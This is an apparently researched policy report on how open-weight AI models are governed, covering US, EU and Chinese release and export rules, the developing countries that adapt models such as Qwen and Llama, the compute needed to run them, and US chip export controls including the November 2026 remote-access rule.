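The government gave up little by exempting Chinese models. A voluntary American scheme could not have obliged Moonshot to hand over Kimi K3 early, and American officials can download and test it after release like anyone else. The exemption for American open models matters more, because Meta may publish a model without review, while OpenAI would have to consider submitting the same model if it were closed. The same day, five Democratic senators wrote to Trump asking for a law to make testing permanent for the most advanced American models. They complained of "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American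 systems while Chinese ones looked cheaper and easier to obtain.

Two bills in Congress bear on open weights, and neither would ban them:

- The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would make companies that train frontier models publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent verification, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.
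- The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would promote American open models at home and abroad, and require regular public notices about the risks of models from foreign adversaries, as Global Times describes it. It was advancing in Congress by early September.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June draft that would have bound only developers that build the most powerful models and have more than US$500 million in annual revenue. Before each release, they would have had to disclose which risks they had assessed, what they found and how they responded, with penalties of up to US$1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). They would not have needed approval, so a developer could have published a risky model if it had reported the risks honestly and followed its own safety plan. Universities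 would not have been bound, because they do not train the most powerful models.

The Leadership Act would bind government agencies rather than developers or users. An Indonesian company could keep using Alibaba's Qwen, and might gain a better American alternative if the promotion worked. The Manhattan Institute would go further and let the leading American laboratories cooperate against distillation without fear of antitrust law, provided they published capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after passing independent risk tests. The institute accepts that few models would be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and harmless to their developers' business.

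### European duties for the largest models

The European Union's AI Act is the main law in force that places safety duties on developers of open-weight models. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers who publish their weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from most of this requirement, unless their model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. An open developer of such a model has the same duties as a closed one. It must evaluate the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, and report serious incidents.

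These duties apply to any developer that puts a model on the European market, including Chinese developers. The law lets the European Commission ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but for an open-weight model that could only end official downloads.

The European threshold is a tenth of what the American one was. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is twice the threshold for European duties, but a fifth of the one that would have triggered the American control on closed weights. China has now proposed the American figure of 10²⁶ operations.

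### China's tiered governance and draft export catalogue

The Chinese government has had good reasons to encourage open release. Developers abroad improve Chinese models, which makes up for some of the shortage of chips, Chinese chipmakers gain models to design for, and China gains influence in poorer countries. Cheung and Wang nevertheless saw growing support in the summer of 2026 for "tiered governance", which would treat models differently according to how sensitive they are. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed a version in May at a meeting convened by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court. Developers of ordinary open models would only have to file a notice. Frontier models would need a security assessment and come under export controls. Core technology relevant to national security would stay closed or be opened only within strict limits.

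On 16 October China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed a rule that would put part of this idea into effect. It would add 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. According to *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin, the proposed bans include models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class of Chinese data, and certain tools that write malicious code. Companies would need a licence to export the core technology of advanced models, including weights, source code and architecture.

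Under the draft, a model counts as advanced if it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion weights, or ranks in the global top ten. The ranking could be by performance, use, safety, training efficiency or something similar, and ChinaTalk notes that the draft doesn't specify who would do the ranking.

The test based on operations would exempt most Chinese models, because many use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a small part of the model processes each token. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of active weights times the number of tokens. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion per token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. The test based on total size is better at catching such models.

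Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM-5.4 would fare quite differently:

| Draft test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ training operations | Probably not met | Probably not met |
| 2 trillion weights | Met, with 2.8 trillion | Not met, with about 750 billion |
| Global top ten | Probably met at release, when it led a ranking for web-interface coding | Unclear |
| Weights already public | Yes, since July | No |

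Kimi K3 is large enough for the licence requirement to apply, but its weights are already public, and the draft exempts technology in the public domain. The rule would therefore affect Moonshot's next models rather than copies of K3 already in use in Nairobi. Alibaba announced plans in September for larger models, with 5 to 10 trillion weights, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

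GLM-5.4 shows how a developer could stay under the size limit. Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か* (2026) reports that the model runs 28 of its layers twice, which adds processing without adding weights. If it matches much larger models, as Z.AI claims, the size test would miss a model as strong as those it is meant to catch, and only the ranking could make it subject to a licence. Akin notes that the ranking at the time of export is the one that counts. A model in the top ten in November might drop out by spring, so Z.AI could avoid needing a licence after a long delay.

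### What the licence would require

A licence requirement for open release could be anything from a formality to a veto. China's commerce ministry says that open-sourcing AI technology would qualify for automatic licences, so companies could export it almost as soon as they had reported it. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, writes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that no procedure yet exists for automatic licences on technology. For imports of goods, China's automatic licences usually take ten working days. Colville expects open releases to continue and thinks the government's main aim is to monitor them. But the requirement would let the ministries delay or block the best models whenever they chose.

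The draft's rules for other ways of reaching a Chinese model depend on where the weights go. Customers abroad could still use a restricted model through an app or API without a licence. Installing it on servers abroad would count as an export, though a Chinese company installing it on its own cloud abroad could get an automatic licence. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國商務部：擬禁出口AI驅動惡意代碼生成與變異技術，確保AI處於人類控制之下* (2026), the ministry also promises easier technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that 29 countries founded in July.

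A university in one of the organisation's member countries might therefore do better under the rule than one elsewhere. Both would depend on Chinese officials for something they can now download. If officials delayed a release, both would have only the hosted version in the meantime.

### After the consultation closed

Public comment ended on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue by early December. *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), a briefing that the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer posted on 3 December, still describes the controls as a proposal. One part has been in force since 16 October and requires companies to register before exporting any listed technology. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), from the Beijing law firm JT&N, counts licensing a model's weights to a foreign user as an export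 that needs registration. It is less clear how this applies to a free download with no named recipient. The registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing.

Registration has not stopped strong releases. DeepSeek published DeepInfer, software that makes models run more efficiently, four days after the announcement. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The draft may have led some developers to release sooner, since anything public before the catalogue takes effect should be exempt.

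Other developers have become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Alibaba launched its latest flagship without publishing the weights. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the draft, because Alibaba had kept an earlier flagship closed too, and companies earn more when customers have to pay for access.

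In August the Indian think tank Takshashila forecast that China would begin to delay foreign releases or restrict its most capable models around late 2028 (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026, *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*). The draft would give the government the means to do so about two years sooner, but Z.AI has started delaying the release of its weights without an order. It published the weights of GLM-5.3 two weeks after launch, under a licence that requires very large providers to pass a security review. It launched GLM-5.4 on 23 November and has promised the weights once its safety work is finished, but has given no date (Xataka, *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*). Until the weights are released, customers can use the model only through Z.AI's own services.

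## What developing countries build on open weights

Delays like Z.AI's affect far more than its own customers, because many governments and companies make their models by adapting foreign open-weight ones. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, indexes AI projects funded by governments outside the United States and China. By June 2026 the index covered 184 projects in 67 countries, including about 63 models, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. Twenty-five of the models were adapted from a named existing model, and 21 were trained from scratch.

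Poorer regions rely more on adaptation. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage* reports a different index, in which adapted open models make up nearly 80% of such work in Africa and Central Asia. The main reason is cost. The chief data officer of GoTo, an Indonesian ride-hailing and payments company, said that training from scratch is often too expensive and that GoTo had adopted continued pretraining instead (Malay Mail, 2025, citing The Straits Times). This means training a finished model further on large amounts of text, in this case in local languages.

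### SEA-LION and Sahabat-AI

The best-known regional model is SEA-LION, from the state-funded programme AI Singapore. Singapore is not a developing country, but the model is meant for all of South-East Asia. In November 2025 the programme switched from Meta's models to Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, according to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). Alibaba had already trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, and for SEA-LION it trained the model on another 100 billion in the region's languages. AI Singapore supplied regional datasets and tested the result.

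For version 4.5, released in May 2026, AI Singapore started from a newer Qwen model with 27 billion weights. It trained the model to match the output probabilities of a Qwen teacher with 397 billion weights, using its own examples in English and seven regional languages, including Burmese, Indonesian and Vietnamese (AI Singapore's *Qwen SEA LION v4.5 27B IT*). This is distillation in the technical sense, and it was possible only because Alibaba had published the teacher's weights. The licence allows commercial use, but AI Singapore warns that it has done no safety training, so a hospital that deployed the model would have to add its own safeguards.

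GoTo adopted SEA-LION in early 2024 and later launched its own family of models, Sahabat-AI, with the telecoms company Indosat. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by Pablo Chavez, lists Sahabat-AI among the models built on Meta's Llama. The 2025 version handles Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese, Balinese and Batak. It interprets searches in GoTo's food-delivery app, and GoTo says more of those searches now end in an order, according to DealStreetAsia's *Indonesia's GoTo, Indosat launch updated version of AI model Sahabat-AI*. Sahabat-AI also powers a voice assistant available to 38 million monthly users of GoTo's payment app, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2*, which does not give the number who use it.

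Indosat told Fortune (2025) that the data and the chips that run the model stay in Indonesia or on users' own servers. A company could not say the same of a closed model that runs only in its provider's data centres abroad.

### N-ATLaS, Sunflower and the Indian models

Nigeria's communications ministry and Awarri Technologies released the language model N-ATLaS in September 2025. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 on about 392 million tokens of questions and answers in English, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. Some of the examples came from open datasets and Nigerian news sites, and the developers translated others with Google Translate and OpenAI's GPT models, according to Awarri Technologies' *N-ATLaS-LLM*. The project therefore relied on hosted access to closed models as well as open weights.

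Hugging Face's *How much did N-ATLaS-LLM move the needle?* (2025), a community article, compares N-ATLaS with the standard chat version of Llama 3 on seven kinds of task. The average score out of 100 rose from 24 to 38 in Yoruba, from 28 to 39 in Igbo and from 29 to 44 in Hausa. When the prompt included worked examples, N-ATLaS reached 48, 49 and 55, compared with 72 in English. With those examples, it was fairly good at sorting Yoruba news by topic (74%) but poor at multiple-choice questions about a Yoruba passage (39%, where guessing gives about 25%). A ministry could reasonably use it to route citizens' messages to the right office, but not to answer questions about a law.

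The developers intend N-ATLaS for chatbots, translation, teaching and government services. There is little sign of wide use so far, and its Hugging Face page showed 259 downloads in a month. The licence limits each project to 1,000 active users without a separate agreement.

Uganda's Sunflower models, which the non-profit Sunbird AI built on Qwen, understand most of the country's languages. Indian developers have both adapted open models and trained their own from scratch. Besides Tamil-Llama, the adapted models include Sarvam-M (2025), which the start-up Sarvam AI built on a Mistral model for ten Indian languages. Sarvam has since trained larger models of its own with government support, and the state-backed BharatGen project also trains from scratch. India has 11 projects in the index, more than any other country, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026).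 It also has a national budget for chips that few other developing countries could match.

### Chinese and American suppliers

Chinese developers clearly lead in downloads and in the number of models that others build on theirs. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and found that Chinese ones overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. Alibaba says its Qwen models have passed 3 billion downloads. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) describes this as a six-month total, but *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (CCPIT, 2026), from a Chinese trade-promotion body, explains that it is the cumulative figure for all platforms. National projects still mostly use American models.

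| Measure | Chinese models | American models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of leading language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million | Lambert and Brand |
| Hugging Face downloads in 2026, to August | 2.05 billion (Qwen alone) | 645 million (Google and Meta) | CCPIT |
| Share of newly adapted models, February 2026 | 69% (Qwen alone) | 11% (Llama alone) | Lambert and Brand |
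| Base models that national projects named, January 2026 | 5 of 36 | 23 of 36 | Consensus Drift |

National projects probably lag behind other developers in adopting Chinese models because governments chose their base models a year or more ago, when Llama was the usual choice. Only one project used Qwen before 2025, and then one more adopted it each quarter. By mid-2026, projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates were using Qwen. Some projects may also rely on Chinese models without saying so. Rakuten released Japan's largest model in March, and the model's configuration files showed that it was built on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*.

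Download figures provide little information about developing countries, because they are grouped by the supplier's country, not the user's. They also measure use only roughly. Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files, including those from automated software tests, while a bank that downloads a model once and copies it to 100 servers adds only one download. Estimates of the Chinese share of downloads vary. Hugging Face (2026) reported 41% for the past year, whereas Longpre and colleagues found 17.1% for the year to August 2025. Longpre's team also included image and speech models, and credited repackaged copies to whoever had repackaged them.

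The projects are better evidence that countries such as Nigeria and Uganda depend on decisions made by a few companies in California and China.

### If new releases stopped

Existing copies would keep working, so Nigeria could use N-ATLaS indefinitely and AI Singapore could keep adapting the Qwen models it has. But they would no longer get improved base models, which provide most of an adapted model's abilities. The text Alibaba used in the extra training for SEA-LION version 4 amounted to less than 0.3% of the text Qwen3 had already been trained on. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, about 38,000 times as many as N-ATLaS added. SEA-LION version 4.5 gets its ability to read images, handle very long documents and write software from Qwen.

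An ageing model is a bigger problem for some tasks than for others. A clinic that sorts patients' messages by urgency will need roughly the same ability next year as it does now. But a software company in Nairobi competes with firms that use the latest hosted models, and a bank has to defend itself against attackers who may use them. N-ATLaS was already behind when it was released because its base model was more than a year old.

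Losing a single supplier would do much less harm. AI Singapore has built versions of SEA-LION on models from Meta, Google and Alibaba, and *SEA-LION v4* includes a version based on Apertus, a Swiss model. A developer that changes base models keeps its local-language data and tests but has to repeat the fine-tuning, which costs little compared with pretraining.

The supply of open models could also shrink without any government action. Chavez pointed out in May that Meta had judged its new Muse Spark model unsuitable for open release and that Alibaba was signalling a more closed approach. Meta has since published new open models, but companies that release models for commercial reasons can stop when it no longer suits their business.

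Non-Chinese models come closer to matching Chinese ones at small sizes than at large sizes. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's index on 3 December, according to Raschka. Mistral released Large 4, a model with a trillion weights, in October. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. It passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, against 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, The Rundown AI reported. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests. OpenAI's gpt-oss models are older, dating from August 2025, but Lambert and Brand found early this year that the larger one was exceptionally popular for its size. AI Singapore uses the larger model to grade SEA-LION's conversations.

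Most national projects need a small multilingual model, and Google is a serious competitor in supplying one. Six of the projects that Chavez counted were built on its open-weight Gemma models, one more than on Qwen. Hugging Face counts 82,506 models derived from Google's and 151,448 derived from Qwen, according to Constellation Research. AI Singapore built version 4.5 of SEA-LION on both Qwen and Gemma, as team member Montalan (2026) announced. LLM Reference's *SEA-LION Models by AI Singapore*, a third-party catalogue, lists a November version that adds Nvidia's Nemotron. If Chinese releases stopped, most of these projects could probably continue with some loss of quality. If American releases stopped as well, the projects would depend mainly on Mistral and on models funded by other governments.

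Those government models are far behind the frontier, and CNAS finds that about two-thirds of the ones trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion weights. They can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents, and the fine-tuned model does this better than Meta's Llama Scout. Most countries also publish their models' weights, so one country's spending can help others.

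### How many chips a model needs

Open weights are of little use to someone who cannot run them. Since all the weights have to fit in the chips' memory, the minimum number of chips is

n = ⌈W × b / M⌉

where W is the number of weights, b is the number of bytes that store each weight, M is the memory of one chip in bytes, and the brackets mean rounding up. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so at one byte each it needs 2.8 terabytes, or 2,800 gigabytes, which fill 35 chips exactly. At half a byte it needs 1,400 gigabytes, or 18 chips.

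| Model | Weights | Bytes per weight | Memory | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1 | 2,800 GB | 35 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 0.5 | 1,400 GB | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 1 | 671 GB | 9 |
| SEA-LION v4.5 | 27 billion | 2 | 54 GB | 1 |
| N-ATLaS | 8 billion | 2 | 16 GB | 1 |

These are minimums, because the text a model is processing also takes up memory. The mixture-of-experts design reduces the processing for each token but not the memory, since the next token may need any of the weights. H100 servers usually hold eight chips, so Kimi K3 would need five servers at one byte per weight, or three at half a byte. If an H100 rents for US$2.50 an hour, five servers would cost US$72,000 for 30 days and three would cost about US$43,000. SEA-LION v4.5 needs one chip, which would cost US$1,800.

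The calculation supports part of the common objection that openness does little for countries without compute. A university in Nairobi could download Kimi K3 but could not run it on its own machines, and few African universities could afford to rent three servers all year. Moonshot's decision to publish the weights makes no direct difference to that university.

The objection is much weaker for small models. In 2023, cloud companies offered Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2017, in Indonesia and South Africa. The larger version has 32 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold N-ATLaS at two bytes per weight or SEA-LION v4.5 at half a byte. Alibaba Cloud says the earlier SEA-LION, with 32 billion weights, runs on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory.

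Most downloads are of small models. Lambert and Brand find that about three-quarters are of models with fewer than 10 billion weights. Among models of every type, those with fewer than 1 billion account for 83% of all downloads so far, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). People may download small models only because they can't run anything larger, so this does not prove that small models are enough. Longpre and colleagues find that in 2025 the average downloaded model had 20.8 billion weights but the median had only 406 million, which they take as a sign that typical developers lack compute. The N-ATLaS results also show how much a small model can still get wrong after fine-tuning.

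Developers who need a larger model can share one, because a single set of servers can answer requests from many organisations. In Indonesia, Indosat's subsidiary Lintasarta already rents out Nvidia H100 chips. Customers still depend on the host's machines, though they can switch hosts. Chatham House calls reliance on foreign open models "significantly better" than reliance on proprietary ones, but notes that it is still dependence. Hosts need chips, so export licensing requirements for chips could limit shared hosting.

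Large open models can also help a developer that uses them only briefly. SEA-LION's teacher, with 397 billion weights, needs five H100s at one byte per weight, so it fits on one server. Renting that server for a week would cost about US$3,400 at the price assumed above. The developer could distil the teacher into a small model that runs on one chip. Publishing the largest models can therefore help poorer countries even though, as the objection says, most of them cannot run those models continuously.

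### Whether restrictions push use out of sight

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in the *Open-Weight Paradox* paper that restricting open models could make AI less safe. Most countries can't train capable models, so open weights are one of their few ways to get AI that they control. If governments restrict these models and offer no supervised alternative, Gomes expects three results:

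- People will use AI through informal channels that nobody monitors.
- Countries will depend more on foreign cloud companies.
- Demand will move to providers outside Western regulation.

Officials would then know less about who uses AI and how. Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from models with extreme capabilities, but argues that displacement may cancel the benefit unless governments also provide something like subsidised access to a monitored cloud.

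None of Gomes's evidence comes from a restriction on open weights. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least US$160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. This shows that wealthy buyers get round controls on hardware, but not that a university would seek out forbidden software. Gomes also cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Those tools were public services, probably mostly hosted ones, and the survey did not compare firms that banned them with firms that did not. The other evidence, two million models on Hugging Face and programs that run compressed models on ordinary computers, shows how far open models have spread while they were legal.

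The paper's closest comparison is with the 1990s, when the United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption and failed because people could copy the code. Weights are just as easy to copy, so the comparison fits models that are already public. If a government banned the use of Qwen, copies would remain on foreign websites and private computers, and users would have a reason to hide them.

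Informal channels cannot supply the weights of a model that its developer never publishes, unless someone steals or leaks them. A start-up in Jakarta would have to keep using an older open model or pay for a hosted one. Its use of a hosted model would be easier to monitor than use on a private server. The second result that Gomes expects would therefore partly offset the first.

Gomes's claim about dependence is better supported than the claim about safety. The national projects and the memory calculation both suggest that countries without open models would have to rely more on foreign providers. Whether they would also turn to unsupervised channels is still a guess. Researchers could test this in the European Union, because Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models does not cover people and companies based there. They could check how many European developers used the models anyway, and how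 many switched to Qwen, Mistral or a hosted service.

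## Chip export controls: from country limits to rented compute

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whether a university or a company that hosts it for others, needs chips, and the US government decides who may buy the best ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. They apply to Nvidia's chips even though TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, because American law extends to foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. They also apply after the first sale, so a company in Singapore that sends a server on to Malaysia may need a licence from BIS, just as Nvidia would.

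BIS classifies chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 can do about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800, which most people round to 16,000. The main controls start at 4,800 TPP. The rules cover the A100, which scores about 5,000, but not the older V100s in Indonesia's and South Africa's cloud regions, which score about 2,000.

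BIS first restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the controls to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, wherever they operate. In May 2026 it confirmed that the controls still cover these companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

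BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over the internet was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could therefore rent one in Malaysia. As a result, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), demand for chips fell in China, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers.

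### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule, whose control on closed weights never took effect, would also have limited chips country by country. Officially the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, it divided the world into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 close allies, such as Japan, Germany and Britain, could buy chips almost freely.
- China, Russia, Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo could buy hardly any.
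- All other countries, including Kenya, Indonesia, India and Brazil, could buy chips up to a limit.

Each country in the middle tier was limited to a total of 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, or about 49,000 H100s (at 16,000 TPP each) for all its buyers together. A government that reached a security agreement with Washington could have doubled its country's limit. Large cloud companies could apply for a special status that let them build beyond the limit, but none could have put more than 7% of its AI compute in any one middle-tier country.

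Small orders did not count towards the limit. Each customer could have bought up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a licence, which the White House described as roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs. At a commonly estimated price of US$30,000 per H100, that is about US$50 million a year, more than almost any university in a developing country could have spent.

Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) describes the rule's purpose as spreading AI to users who raised no security concerns while keeping advanced American technology from strategic competitors. The limits on the middle tier were also meant to keep frontier training in the United States and allied countries. Middle-tier countries could have had enough chips to run models widely and train modest ones, but frontier training needs so many that a single developer would have used most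 of its country's three-year allowance.

The Trump administration dropped the rule after industry and allied governments protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS repealed it on 19 November 2026 without enforcing it, so there is no evidence of how well the limits would have worked or how much they would have cost middle-tier countries. The controls that replaced them set no country-wide limits and are designed to keep chips and computing power from reaching China through other countries. Kenya therefore has no quota, but a Kenyan data centre has to know who its customers are.

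### Licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil

The repeal was part of a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect the same day. It is an interim final rule, so companies must obey it while BIS collects comments and decides whether to change it. Anyone, including a foreign university or government, may comment until 19 January 2027. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the text, according to a BIS press release (2026). The rule uses "super intelligence" to mean any AI, because a presidential order told agencies to replace the usual term.

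The rule's licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also applies when controlled chips pass from one company to another within each country. BIS chose these countries because it sees an "unacceptable risk of diversion", meaning that buyers might send the chips on to China. Officials decide applications case by case. According to National Law Review, they consider American security and foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work, and how closely it cooperates with BIS on enforcement. A Brazilian university's chances of getting a licence therefore depend partly on its government's record.

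The exemption for buyers headquartered in the United States also covers foreign companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The exporter must file a monthly report by the first business day of the following month, listing the companies involved and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity.

An Indonesian university that wanted a single server would have had an easier time under the Diffusion Rule, because a server's eight H100s are far below the limit of the rule's small-order exception. BIS abolished that exception when it repealed the rest of the rule. A few other exceptions survive, such as one for manufacturing, but most do not apply to the five countries. Small Indonesian buyers are worse off than they would have been under the Diffusion Rule, which critics attacked as too broad, but large ones no longer face a national quota.

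The Commerce Secretary can add other countries to the five after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. BIS also warns that it could restrict imports from countries whose governments tolerate evasion, require more licences for them or lower their status in the export-control system. A country that imported many more chips than its own companies seemed to need could be added to the list, so Kenya could lose its present freedom.

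### The older country groups

Chip exports to many other countries already needed licences because those countries belong to groups that BIS drew up for other purposes. The official table of groups is in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. Group D:1 covers national security concerns, D:4 covers missile technology, and D:5 contains the countries under an American arms embargo. Exporting controlled chips to a country in any of these three groups requires a licence, with exceptions for some close partners such as Israel.

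Seventeen developing countries outside D:5 need licences because they are in D:1 or D:4. They are Armenia, Azerbaijan, Cambodia, Egypt, Georgia, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Moldova, Mongolia, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam and Yemen. D:5 includes China, Russia, Afghanistan, Belarus, the Central African Republic, Cuba, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Haiti, Iran, Iraq, Lebanon, Libya, Myanmar, Nicaragua, North Korea, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Syria, Venezuela and Zimbabwe.

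How officials treat an application depends heavily on the group, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) sets out:

| Destination | Licence for an H100 | How officials review it |
|---|---|---|
| In none of the groups, such as Kenya, Nigeria or India | Not needed for most buyers | Not applicable |
| D:1 or D:4, such as Vietnam, Pakistan or Egypt | Needed | They presume approval |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Needed, except for American-owned buyers | Case by case |
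| D:5, such as Haiti or the Democratic Republic of the Congo | Needed | They presume refusal |

A buyer in Pakistan thus starts with a better chance of approval than one in Brazil. That makes sense only if the rule is meant to stop chips from reaching China through the busiest trading routes, because Washington does not generally trust Pakistan more than Brazil on security. Officials can still override the presumption and refuse a Pakistani buyer they distrust.

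The treatment of the embargoed countries is harder to explain. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed BIS policy for China and Macau in January 2026, so that BIS now decides case by case whether to let them have certain chips below the top level, such as Nvidia's H200. The change did not extend to the other embargoed countries. A Haitian hospital that wants an H200 therefore faces a presumption of refusal, while a Chinese technology company does not, although China is the main reason for the controls.

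The groups also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Cambodia left D:5 on 3 February 2026, after it reached a trade agreement with the United States, according to Mondaq's *Bureau Of Industry And Security Issues Final Rule Removing Cambodia* (2026). It remains in D:1, so chips sent there still need a licence, but officials now presume approval, and a Cambodian company operating abroad no longer counts as coming from an embargoed country. Sellers may not notice such changes. The law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), published in late November, still included Cambodia among the embargoed countries.

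Syria's position is less clear. The State Department took Syria off the embargo list on 1 October, according to Steptoe's *Important ITAR Update For Syria* (2026), and BIS's table gives the State Department's list priority when the two differ. But BIS had not changed its rules by mid-October, and Syria was still subject to other strict controls. A cautious seller will probably keep refusing Syrian customers until BIS acts.

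### The 12 million TPP threshold

The November rule also controls rented compute, in any country. A supplier needs a licence to send chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies from restricted countries. Those are companies whose own headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's, are in Macau or a D:5 country. Using the rounded score for an H100:

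12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 chips

The licence requirement starts above the threshold, so the 751st chip would trigger it. With the exact score of 15,832, the 758th chip would do so. National Law Review has worked out the equivalents for newer hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
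| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 linked B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

Because the threshold is fixed, it will take fewer chips to reach it with each generation, but it is still high for an ordinary customer. Renting 750 H100s for 30 days at US$2.50 an hour each would cost US$1.35 million. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, so 750 of those chips would have needed about five months. A company below the threshold can therefore train a good model slowly, but not one frontier model after another.

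Companies cannot avoid the threshold just by dividing the chips between buildings. BIS counts data centres together if a network lets them share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. A Chinese laboratory could rent 700 H100s in each of several unconnected centres and use them to answer customers' questions. If it connected the centres to train one model, BIS would probably count them together.

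The control also applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre in Nairobi buys 2,000 H100s for African customers and later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as a new transfer, and the centre's owner or operator needs a licence. Officials will review these applications case by case. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that data centres already serving such customers must have received a licence, not just applied for one, by 17 February 2027 to continue. The requirement applies to centres supplying a "significant volume" of compute, a term the rule does not define.

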